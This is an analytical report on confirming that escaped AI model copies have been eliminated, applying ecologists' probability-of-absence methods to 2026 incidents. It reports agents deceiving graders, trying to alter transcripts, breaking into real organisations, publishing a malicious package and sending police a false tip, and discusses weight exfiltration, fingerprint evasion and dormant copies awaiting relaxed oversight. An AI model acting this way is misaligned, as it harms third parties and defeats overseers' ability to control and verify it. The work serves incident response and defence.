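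For a clean-up, the trouble with a false record is that everyone who reads it makes the same mistake. Suppose responders search the logs for signs that an agent created a hidden account, and they would notice 95% of such signs. If their prior is 0.5 and they find nothing, PoA is 0.95. Now suppose there is a 7% chance that the relevant entry is false. PoA drops to 0.90, and it can never pass 0.93, however many times they reread the logs. (The 7% is only for illustration. The chance that any particular entry was false was much lower in these transcripts, but an agent trying to hide an account would falsify exactly the entry that mattered.)

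Responders therefore need a record that the agents could not change, or at least did not. In July, the agents' chains of thought served as that record. Agents wrote openly about their plans to deceive the grader, and METR found no evidence that any had tried to disguise its reasoning. Other companies' records are better still. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the same outside storage account and the address of OpenAI's package store. To hide that connection, an agent would have had to falsify both companies' records.

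Agents also tried to edit their transcripts. METR saw no attempt succeed up to 13 July, but could not rule out success in the following days, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems. OpenAI copied the message board for the investigation on 20 July, after agents had gained that control. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the board, because it never saw one manage to delete a message and agents had little reason to do so. However, METR had no transcripts from the days when deletion would have been easiest.

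### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents only after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have had internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and within a day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test that was supposed to have no internet connection. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the connection open.

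Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third. A lack of complaints from victims is therefore weak evidence that an agent did no harm. OpenAI's report leaves open whether a model copied itself out, but Anthropic said that Claude had not done so in any of these incidents, and that the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems.

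In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it, and deleting the original did not undo those downloads. Claude also took credentials from one of these systems, which belonged to a security company, and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

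The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic searched. Four of the six belonged to the same incident, which made that incident easier to find. If a search detects 80% of bad runs, it has about a 0.2% chance of missing an incident spread over four runs, but a 20% chance of missing one confined to a single run. Anthropic does not estimate in its post how often its search would miss a bad run.

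The review missed an incident, though for another reason. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent to search the many records quickly, and that the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering files for METR. It contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, three months before the earliest case then known. As with the unsearched valleys, the incident lay outside the area searched, so reading the original 141,006 runs more carefully would not have found it.

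The July review did not cover two other cases because they happened outside Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one of them, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing.

Anthropic disclosed the other case on 9 October. On 18 July, five days before the review began, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police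 called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests the day after rebuilding the package store, before confirming that its own monitoring was reliable, and learnt from the next attack what that monitoring could miss.

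## Estimating the probability that no AI copy remains

After a model escapes, responders who have stopped finding copies could use the ecologists' formula to estimate the probability of absence (PoA). Nobody seems to have published such a calculation for a real incident, and most of the inputs are unknown, so the example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the method and its weak points.

### Three places a copy could be

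Suppose agents running on a developer's private model have broken out. The developer has shut down every instance it knows about, but the agents may have been able to access the weights. A remaining copy could be on the developer's own systems, in a commercial cloud or public repository, or on private or offline hardware, such as a home computer or an unplugged drive. For each place, responders need a prior probability that a copy is there and a surveillance sensitivity (SSe), with the design prevalence set at a single copy.

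| Where a copy could be | Prior | SSe | PoA after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own systems | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.988 |
| Commercial clouds and public repositories | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.957 |
| Private or offline hardware | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.952 |
| Anywhere | 0.68 | | 0.90 |

The developer's own systems have the lowest prior because the model was there to begin with, and the highest SSe because staff can inspect every disk. Private hardware has the highest prior because a copy is least likely to have reached it, and the lowest SSe because almost nobody could find one there. The bottom row multiplies the figures above it, which assumes that the three places are independent.

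The searches raise the overall probability of absence from 0.68 to 0.90, but more searching of the same kind cannot raise it much further. Even perfect searches of the developer's systems and the clouds would raise overall PoA only to 0.952, the PoA for private hardware. Searching private hardware raised its PoA only slightly, from a prior of 0.950. To raise it to 0.99, responders would need an SSe of 0.81, which would mean inspecting about four-fifths of the privately owned computers and drives that might hold a copy.

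Better evidence that the weights never left would be more useful. Raising the prior for private hardware from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts overall PoA to 0.94. Raising SSe in the clouds from 0.60 to 0.90, a large and expensive improvement, lifts it to 0.93.

### Evidence that the weights never left

Responders can calculate that prior with the same formula, by searching for a transfer instead of a copy. Suppose investigators estimate from the agents' motives and access that the chance no weights left is 0.70, then find no suspicious transfer in the records of outgoing data. If the records would have revealed a transfer 88% of the time, the probability that nothing left rises to 0.95, the prior in the table. If they would have revealed a transfer only half the time, it rises to 0.82, and overall PoA in the example would be 0.79, even with the prior for clouds unchanged.

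The size of the weights helps with this estimate, because large transfers are conspicuous. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published by Anthropic in May 2025, describes limits on how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its models' weights. Anybody stealing the weights would have to send them slowly to stay under the limit, and so would risk detection for longer. Anthropic called these controls preliminary, and said that introducing them had forced it to work out how data leaves its internal systems. That knowledge could matter as much as the limits in a later clean-up, because responders can search only the records of known routes.

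Compression weakens this advantage. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress weights much more than a company that has to run the model efficiently, because the thief can repair the damage later with further training. They put the achievable compression at 16 to 100 times, with little loss of performance.

Their model of a theft shows how this affects the prior. If monitoring has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, and the transfer takes T days, the theft goes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. In one of their scenarios, a thief steals a model with 1.8 trillion parameters a little at a time, hidden in ordinary text and image responses. On their assumptions, the transfer takes about 118 days uncompressed and less than four days with 32-fold compression. They assume a p of 0.1%, which gives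 an 11% chance of detecting the uncompressed transfer and a 0.4% chance of detecting the compressed one. Finding nothing with such weak monitoring would hardly change the prior.

The compression results come from much smaller models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters lost only 1.6 points on a standard knowledge test after roughly 16-fold compression and retraining. A model with 7 billion parameters, which the team retrained far less, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test after about tenfold compression. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can say how well their largest models would perform after similar compression, although Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress.

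A developer can also check the model's responses for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that reruns the model on a separate, trusted server. A language model picks each token partly at random, but with the same random seed it should pick nearly the same tokens again, so a response altered to carry data stands out. On a public model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the capacity for hidden data by more than 99.5%. With that reduction, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

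If the thief could compress the model 100-fold, the 200 days would become two. The check also covers only one way out, so it cannot detect weights that leave through a stolen backup or a development machine. The agents in the Hugging Face incident reached the internet through a package store. Rinberg and colleagues add that the check does not protect against a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour. The trusted server would be running the same model, so it would produce the same response and the check would find no mismatch.

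If a copy is found, a hidden mark could show when it left and from where. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit code for the time and location in one layer of a model in a tenth of a second. The code could still be read without errors after further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. Such marks could help trace AI copies as DNA helped trace the rats on Lord Howe Island. If each server's copy had its own mark, responders who found a copy in November could tell whether it had left during a break-in in July or in a later theft.

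### Searching clouds and public repositories

The SSe of 0.60 for clouds and public repositories is an average of two searches. Software would recognise a copy in a public repository 98% of the time, while a cloud provider would notice and report a copy in a customer's private storage 22% of the time. The average assumes that a copy is equally likely to be in either place, but somebody hiding a stolen model has little reason to publish it. If only one copy in ten is in a public repository, SSe drops to 0.30, and PoA for this part of the search drops from 0.957 to 0.93.

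The high figure for public repositories is realistic, at least for copies that nobody has tried to disguise. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) describes a way to compare two models' weights that ignores changes, such as reordering, that leave the model's answers the same. At a threshold that would falsely match 1% of unrelated pairs, the method recognised 82 of 83 models that developers had trained from a known parent. It missed one smaller model, which its developer had cut out of a larger one and then trained to imitate it. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters each costs about $30, excluding download time.

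A false-alarm rate of 1% is a serious problem in a search of a public repository. On 23 November 2026, Hugging Face held 3,265,679 models, of which about 442,000 had a text-generation tag. Checking the text-generation models against one escaped model would produce about 4,400 false matches, and somebody would have to rule out each one before using the PoA formula.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a scanner designed to avoid false accusations, even if it misses more copies. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's file, which is about 15 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, and takes about two minutes per model. At that speed, twenty machines could scan all 442,000 text generators in a month. In tests, the scanner identified the right parent for all 13 models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons. Because these samples are small, the true detection rate could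 be as low as 79% at 95% confidence, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.8%, above the 1% that already causes trouble.

Some alterations make a copy much harder to match than others. On Ritch's scale, unrelated models are about 1.57 apart. Compressing a model to four bits per number moves it 0.26 from the original, and compressing it to three bits moves it 0.53, so both would still be recognisable. After long further training, the typical distance was 1.44, which is close to unrelated. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that its comparison also recognised fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants, and remained stable when a copy was disguised in a way that left its answers unchanged. None of these methods can recognise a distilled imitation.

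Private cloud storage is much harder to search. A provider can see how much customers store, which processors they rent and how much data they transfer. But it does not normally read their files, and it cannot read files that customers have encrypted with their own keys. There seems to be no published estimate of how often a provider would notice an unauthorised model and report it, so the 22% above is a guess. The incidents of 2026 are not encouraging, since two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Like public sightings of nutria, reports from providers would probably have a low chance of detecting a copy in any one place but would cover more places than any search team could.

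Investigators can test a suspect model without seeing its files if it answers questions through a website or an app. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) question the suspect, then calculate how probable each token of its answers would have been if the original model had written them. They compare this with the same calculation for several unrelated models. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 3% of unrelated models, the method identified between 54% and 100% of the models derived from an original, depending on which original it was. Earlier methods that use only a model's answers identified 33% to 76%, while methods that examine its internals mostly identified about 90%.

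Such a test could help find a copy that somebody was selling as their own product, but not a stored copy or one that worked only for whoever controlled it.

### Planting copies to measure the search

Responders could measure SSe by planting harmless decoys and counting how many the searchers find, much as ecologists do with tagged animals. Staff who are not involved in the search would hide the decoys, such as small, safe models with a secret mark, on randomly chosen machines. To support the example's SSe of 0.95 for the developer's own systems at 95% confidence, the searchers would have to find 59 out of 59 decoys.

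No laboratory seems to have published a test of this kind. The closest match is a recommendation in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident that organisations keep attacking their own systems with red-team agents to check that key protections still hold. These attacks would show whether the defences can stop an intruder, but not whether responders would find a copy the intruder had left.

OpenAI's clean-up included something like an accidental decoy, the low-traffic checkpoint that staff found six days late. One late discovery is not enough to estimate a rate, but it suggests that an SSe of 0.95 may be optimistic for a developer's own systems. If the SSe there were 0.50, the overall PoA in the example would be 0.81.

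The result would also depend on which decoys the staff chose. The decoys should include the kinds that are hardest to find, because searchers might find every full-sized copy in the main storage area and still miss a compressed one on a machine that nobody uses. Staff could test the records of outgoing data in the same way, by sending dummy files out through the network and checking whether anybody noticed. That test would probably be the most valuable, because the prior for offline copies depends on those records. The developer could also rent ordinary cloud accounts, with the providers' agreement, and store decoys in them. There would be little point in planting decoys on private hardware, because everybody already expects SSe to be close to zero there.

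### Dormant copies and growing ones

The example treats each search as a single event, but responders would probably keep watching for months. As with nutria, how much they gain by waiting depends on whether the survivors multiply. The table below starts with a single copy and assumes each copy has a 2% chance of being detected each week.

| Weeks of watching | Chance of detection if the copy stays dormant | Chance of detection if copies double every week |
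|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.18 | >0.999 |
| 52 | 0.65 | >0.999 |

By the tenth week, there would be 512 growing copies, and the chance that responders had detected none of them by then is about one in a billion. A single dormant copy would probably still be undetected. At a 2% chance of detection each week, responders would have to wait almost three years for a 95% chance of finding it. Even 2% is a high estimate for a stored file. If the file is on a disconnected drive, the weekly chance is zero and waiting does not help.

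Responders would not know whether a surviving copy was dormant or growing. Suppose they start with a PoA of 0.50 and treat the two kinds of survivor as equally likely. After ten weeks with no detections, PoA is 0.71. Almost all of the remaining 29% is the chance of a dormant copy, which ten weeks of monitoring is unlikely to detect. If they had assumed that every survivor would multiply, they would have calculated a PoA of more than 0.999.

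Between these extremes, five running copies that never multiplied would have a 64% chance of detection in ten weeks. A person or an AI system trying to avoid attention could therefore keep some copies running for a while by limiting their number.

### Copies that come back

A stored copy can return to places that responders have already cleared. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental losses of control from adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start up again once responders relaxed their emergency measures. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to eliminate the threat before they lift those measures, but the paper's framework largely leaves out how to verify that they have.

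In the example, copying back would lower PoA for the clouds but not overall PoA, which already includes the chance of an offline copy. It could help responders by bringing the copy somewhere they can search. Suppose an offline copy has a 10% chance each month of returning to a cloud, or 72% over a year. With an SSe of 0.60 in the clouds, responders would have about a 43% chance of finding an offline copy this way. Watching the clouds for a year would therefore raise SSe for private hardware from 0.05 to 0.46, and PoA for private hardware from 0.952 to 0.972.

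This may be the only practical way to search drives that nobody can inspect. It fails if the copy stays where it is or returns only after surveillance ends. If a responder announced an end date for surveillance, an adversary would know how long to wait.

### When the three places are not independent

The overall figure of 0.90 assumes that whether one place holds a copy is independent of whether the others do. In practice, a model that had reached a private computer might well have passed through a cloud, and in that case an empty search of the clouds would also be evidence that private hardware holds no copy. If every leak put a copy in a cloud and half also put one on private hardware, with the priors still at 0.90 and 0.95, the same empty searches would give an overall PoA of 0.95.

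Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. The priors for clouds and for private hardware both depend on the records of outgoing data. If those records are incomplete, or if agents have falsified them as they did some transcripts in July, both priors are too high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the records are worthless, in which case both priors should have been 0.50. Overall PoA then drops from 0.90 to 0.86. If responders later learnt that the records were worthless, it would drop to 0.36, even though the searches had found nothing.

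Search methods for AI copies, like those for finding pigs, can share a weakness. If file matching and providers' reports relied on the same incomplete list of accounts, using both would achieve no more than using one. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face incident and now says that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, because agents may attack the controls themselves.

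### Hiding from the search

A rat may avoid traps, but it does not know where the manager plans to set them next. A capable AI system, or a person who had stolen a model, might find out how responders were searching and hide the copy accordingly. The detection probability would then depend on what the adversary knew, and tests with decoys could greatly overestimate it.

Research on recognising models suggests that this concern is realistic. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against the weaknesses of ten recent methods for identifying a model. The attacks defeated all ten while keeping the model useful. Earlier tests of such methods had mostly covered ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning. Ritch did not test *Spanner* against an adversary, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that their scanner is not meant to catch an adversary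 who has the resources for large-scale retraining.

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested a statistical mark that the owner builds into a model. The mark was still detectable after fine-tuning, pruning and compression, and it withstood the active adversaries in the study. These results are a good reason to mark models before anything goes wrong, but they don't establish the probability of detecting the mark after a new attack by an adversary who has read the paper.

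A sceptic could reasonably conclude that PoA means nothing against an opponent like this. SSe assumes that the survivor did not choose its location to avoid detection, but an adversary would choose the place where detection is least likely. In the example, any copy outside the developer's own systems would therefore be on private hardware, where SSe is only 0.05.

The best reply is to also calculate PoA for the case where the adversary evaded some or all of the searches, which shows responders how much of their confidence would remain. Even if a search that finds nothing doesn't raise PoA, it cannot lower it below the prior.

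| Assumption about any surviving copy | Overall PoA |
|---|---|
| It makes no attempt to hide | 0.90 |
| If it left the developer's systems, it is on private hardware | 0.85 |
| It can evade every search | 0.68 |

The 0.68 is the product of the three priors, the same estimate we would have without any search. Readers who think a very capable adversary is likely can use it, and those who think a forgotten checkpoint is the only plausible survivor can use 0.90. If the two figures lead to different decisions, the disagreement is about the adversary, and more searching of the same kind will not settle it.

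Responders can also make it harder for an adversary to adapt by choosing at random which machines to search. Suppose they search a fifth of a data centre's machines each week, thoroughly enough to find any copy on them. If they follow a fixed order, an adversary who knows it can keep moving the copy to machines they have just checked. If they choose at random each week, moving the copy doesn't improve its chance of lasting ten weeks, which is 11%. Each move would also send a large file across a network that somebody may be watching.

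Some limits apply however clever the adversary is. A running copy needs hardware and power, and a copy that stays dormant to avoid detection does nothing in the meantime. Gruetzemacher argues for basing defences on such physical and mathematical limits instead of trying to outwit a system that may be more intelligent than its pursuers.

This reply is weakest where it relies on the priors. An adversary who could evade every search might also have got past the limits on outgoing data and altered the records. If we assume such an adversary, the priors should be lower too, and 0.68 is too high. The size of the error depends mostly on whether the developer kept records of outgoing data where the model could not reach them, and started doing so before the model had any reason to hide.

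## What responders could declare, and who should confirm it

After a model escapes, responders have to decide when to reconnect networks, restart tests and tell the public that the incident is over. Two published response plans describe in detail how to stop a rogue AI, but neither contains a test for whether it is gone.

### How published plans end an incident

Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment and threat neutralization. Containment stops an AI system from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks or power, but copies may survive. Neutralization deals with those copies. It has to come before responders lift containment, or any surviving copies will be free to operate again.

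For accidental losses of control, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to oversee, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. Systems would restart in a restricted "safe mode" and stay in it until somebody had verified that the threat was gone. Against an AI system that is resisting, officials would first isolate particular machines, then shut down networks and, in the worst case, power. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified success. Gruetzemacher leaves verification outside the paper's scope, so officials following this plan would not know what counts as verifying success.

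The plan's one alternative to searching is to replace the network and computing equipment, which would give nearly complete confidence that no copies remain. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this on a large scale unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Vermeer (2025) examines three extreme measures: nuclear detonations in space to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer finds all three unreliable. Shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its eradication without the internet. The detonations might destroy some copies, but the AI might restore itself from backups.

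A hunting tool comes closest to eradication, but Vermeer does not explain how its operators would know that it had finished. When it stopped finding copies, they would know only that a search of unknown surveillance sensitivity (SSe) was no longer finding any. A tool that spread by copying itself would also have to be removed afterwards. Vermeer would therefore prefer the kind that competes with the rogue AI to have a built-in off switch, but warns that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

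Other work from RAND is mostly about earlier stages. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Their main recommendations include containing incidents rapidly and flexibly and practicing escalation regularly. An outline for response planning by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) focuses on institutions and governance, according to Gruetzemacher.

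*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises in which participants played senior US officials facing a huge cyberattack. Halfway through, they learnt that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Participants wanted a plan for identifying compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, and indicated that the US had not done the work needed to write one or carry it out. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

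*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines an incident's persistence by how hard it is to stop the AI from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. By that measure, an incident could be over while a copy remained in storage. The playbook also describes a "suspended" loss of control, in which an AI system could cause a disaster but has not yet done so. People may not know whether safeguards are holding the system back or it is still gathering resources.

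Stix and colleagues recommend acting as if this were always the situation. That is a sensible reason to keep monitoring, but it gives responders no date for reconnecting a network. They also call for emergency response plans that are easy to carry out, but do not give a full account of what is needed, which they leave to later work.

### Four declarations

Responders could make four separate declarations, each with its own evidence and consequences. If they can announce only that the incident is over, they must either say nothing or claim more than the evidence supports.

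| Declaration | Evidence needed | Measures that could end | Watch that must continue | Finding that would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known instances have stopped | A list of instances, checked against records that agents could not alter | Emergency blocks on services the agents were attacking, once owners have replaced stolen credentials | Alerts for activity by the model or its accounts | An instance from the list running again, or one missing from the list |
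| No copy or residue found in named systems | A search with a stated SSe for a single copy, measured with decoys | Quarantine of those systems | Repeat searches of randomly chosen machines | An unauthorised copy or a working stolen password in those systems |
| No evidence that weights left | Records of outgoing data, with a measured chance that they would show a transfer | Emergency limits and searches at cloud providers | Checks of public repositories, and reports from providers | An unexplained transfer, a serious gap in the records, or a copy found outside |
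| No unauthorised copy exists anywhere | The evidence above, plus a probability of absence (PoA) for every place a copy could be, above a threshold fixed beforehand | The remaining emergency measures | Routine monitoring for a new escape | An unauthorised copy anywhere |

Responders can make the first declaration within hours, but it is reliable only if their list is complete. The declaration should name the models and checkpoints it covers, since OpenAI shut down another checkpoint a day after announcing that it had deactivated its prototype. Even with a complete list, the developer should keep the weights locked and the tests paused, because stopping the instances does not remove the passwords or code they left behind.

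The second declaration needs to state the SSe in the same sentence. Suppose two developers each start with a prior of 0.80, search their own systems and find no copy. If the first search had an SSe of 0.95 and the second 0.50, the PoA is 0.99 for the first developer's systems and 0.89 for the second's, yet both developers could truthfully announce that they had found nothing. The announcement also has to identify the systems searched, since Anthropic found its fourth break-in among records that its first review had missed.

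"No evidence that weights left" is the easiest declaration to abuse, because a developer that kept no records could also make it. A better version would be "if a transfer had happened, our records had an 88% chance of showing it, and they show none". In the earlier example, records of that quality raised the probability that no weights had left from 0.70 to 0.95, while without any records it would have stayed at 0.70.

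The second and third declarations do not depend on each other, so responders could make them in either order. If staff later found a stored copy on a forgotten company server, the developer would have to withdraw the second and fourth declarations but not the third. If a copy turned up on a stranger's computer, the third and fourth would be false, but the second could still be true.

Responders usually cannot justify the fourth declaration. In the earlier example, the overall PoA was 0.90 after every search had found nothing, so one in ten such declarations would be false. If anybody may download the model, nobody can justify this declaration. The developer could still use the other three to explain what it had done and what it did not know.

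When responders make a declaration, they should also publish the conditions for withdrawing it. Otherwise, a developer that finds another copy will be tempted to call it a separate incident, as some of those involved in the Lord Howe Island eradication did with the rats found later.

### When to lift emergency measures

Gruetzemacher suggests that officials use severe containment only if they expect the AI to do at least as much damage as the containment would. The same comparison applies to keeping a measure in place, and the result can change from week to week. A network shutdown lasting days could disrupt supply chains, and long power cuts would endanger people who depend on medical equipment.

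Suppose PoA is 0.90 and lifting the measures while a copy survives would cost $100 billion. If responders have a 2% chance each week of finding a copy that has survived, waiting one more week has a 0.2% chance of preventing that loss and is worth $200 million on average. Keeping a research model locked away for a week probably costs less, but shutting down a country's networks would cost far more.

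The result would be different if survivors were multiplying and responders had a 50% chance of finding one that week. Waiting would then be worth $5 billion. A severe measure can therefore be worth keeping for the first few weeks, when searchers are likely to find any growing population, but not for the months it might take to find a dormant copy. (As with the cost rule for islands, this calculation fails if nobody can put a price on the loss, and Vermeer considers his three measures only for threats of that kind.)

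Severe measures are hard to justify for smaller incidents. Stix and colleagues separate minor incidents from more serious ones at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. A national network shutdown could easily cost more than that.

A shutdown may stop the AI from doing harm, but waiting under one also yields weaker evidence that no copies remain than waiting with the network on. A copy cut off from the internet sends no traffic to detect, and cloud providers may be unable to run remote searches or report what they find. Weed crews have a similar problem in a drought, when few seeds sprout and a field without seedlings may still be full of seeds.

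Responders could learn more by reconnecting a small part of the network and watching it closely. Suppose any surviving copy would restart there, and monitoring had an 80% chance of detecting it within a month. If they found nothing in that month, PoA would rise from 0.90 to 0.98. The rest of the network would still be off, so a copy that did restart could do only limited damage.

The trial might not fool an adversary. The dormant copies that Gruetzemacher describes might include a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when officials seem to be relaxing their measures. If the program waited for a full reopening, the trial would not detect the copies. If there were a 50% chance that a surviving copy would wait, the month without a detection would raise PoA only to 0.94.

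Officials should also consider how quickly they could restore a measure after lifting it. They can lift a network block early if they could put it back within an hour, because a mistake would have less time to cause damage. They should be slower to erase preserved disks or give more staff access to the locked weights, because those steps are hard to undo and waiting does little harm. Better methods of recognising altered weights may also later reveal a copy on a disk that appears clean today.

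### What the smallpox declaration covered

In the late 1970s, the World Health Organization (WHO) had to decide whether it could declare smallpox eradicated. The last person to catch the disease naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia who fell ill in October 1977. WHO required at least two years without a case, under active surveillance, before a country could be certified free of smallpox. In 1978, it offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a case that proved to be smallpox.

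International commissions of outside experts reviewed the evidence from countries where smallpox had recently spread, and visited many of those countries to check it. A Global Commission then reviewed the worldwide evidence and certified eradication in December 1979. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member countries vote, accepted the result in May 1980. The people who ran the eradication programme supplied most of the evidence, but did not make the final decision on whether it was sufficient.

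Two years was a long wait for smallpox because one case usually led to the next within two or three weeks. A hidden outbreak would have had to pass through about 40 rounds of infection without anybody reporting it. Even if each round had only a 10% chance of being reported, the chance of missing all 40 would be about 1.5%. Smallpox eradication was also unusually easy to certify because the disease had no animal hosts and caused an obvious rash.

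The wait was evidence only about infections in people, because frozen virus in a laboratory infects nobody unless it escapes. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox there and died. WHO then pressed laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. Since the mid-1980s, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have had permission to keep the virus. They still hold it for research, and WHO's members have repeatedly postponed its destruction.

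In July 2014, staff clearing out a US government laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, found forgotten vials labelled as smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found smallpox DNA in six of them and grew live virus from two. The discovery contradicted the belief that all the remaining virus was in the two authorised laboratories, but not the 1980 declaration, which was that people had stopped catching smallpox.

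The same distinction applies to running and stored copies of an AI model. A developer that keeps its own encrypted copy, as OpenAI has, should also say so, because otherwise the public may take "removed" to mean the model no longer exists. Rewarding reports could also help, since people who rent out computers may have little reason to report a suspicious customer, and a payment would cost far less than searching every rented machine.

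### What outside evaluators can see and publish

AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators who could act somewhat like the smallpox commissions. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

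Greater access has not always meant that the public sees more evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

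METR had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential details that might help competitors move faster. One likely reason for the difference is that METR had seen more that was worth keeping secret.

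METR could disagree with Anthropic despite the company's right to redact. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the review's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers therefore knew that important evidence was missing, although they could not check it.

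OpenAI's terms are broadly similar. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These agreements could be a large improvement on the July review, which involved six days of visits and did not test whether OpenAI had removed everything.

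Before evaluators confirm a removal, they and the company should agree on what the company cannot redact. Some secrecy is reasonable, because the locations of monitoring equipment or the limits of a company's records could help somebody hide a copy. But the prior, the SSe, the number of decoys planted and found, and a general description of any systems left out would reveal little to a competitor, and without them readers would have to take the PoA on trust. The company should also not be able to delay a notice withdrawing a declaration, since other organisations may need to protect themselves at once.

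Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, believes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Planting decoys is a repeatable test, and the outside evaluators should choose and hide the decoys, because the developer's own staff might choose the kinds of copy that their tools already recognise.

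An evaluator working inside a company could check the first two declarations and examine the records behind the third, but could not search another company's computers. Smith and colleagues report that even the US government would need information from the owners and operators of affected networks. Anthropic is in early discussions about evaluation with Hugging Face, which could search the public models it hosts. Someone else would still have to check that search, and private storage at cloud providers in several countries would remain unsearched. The smallpox commissions could inspect a country because its government let them in. Outside evaluators would need similar permission from every cloud provider, which a contract with one AI developer cannot give them.
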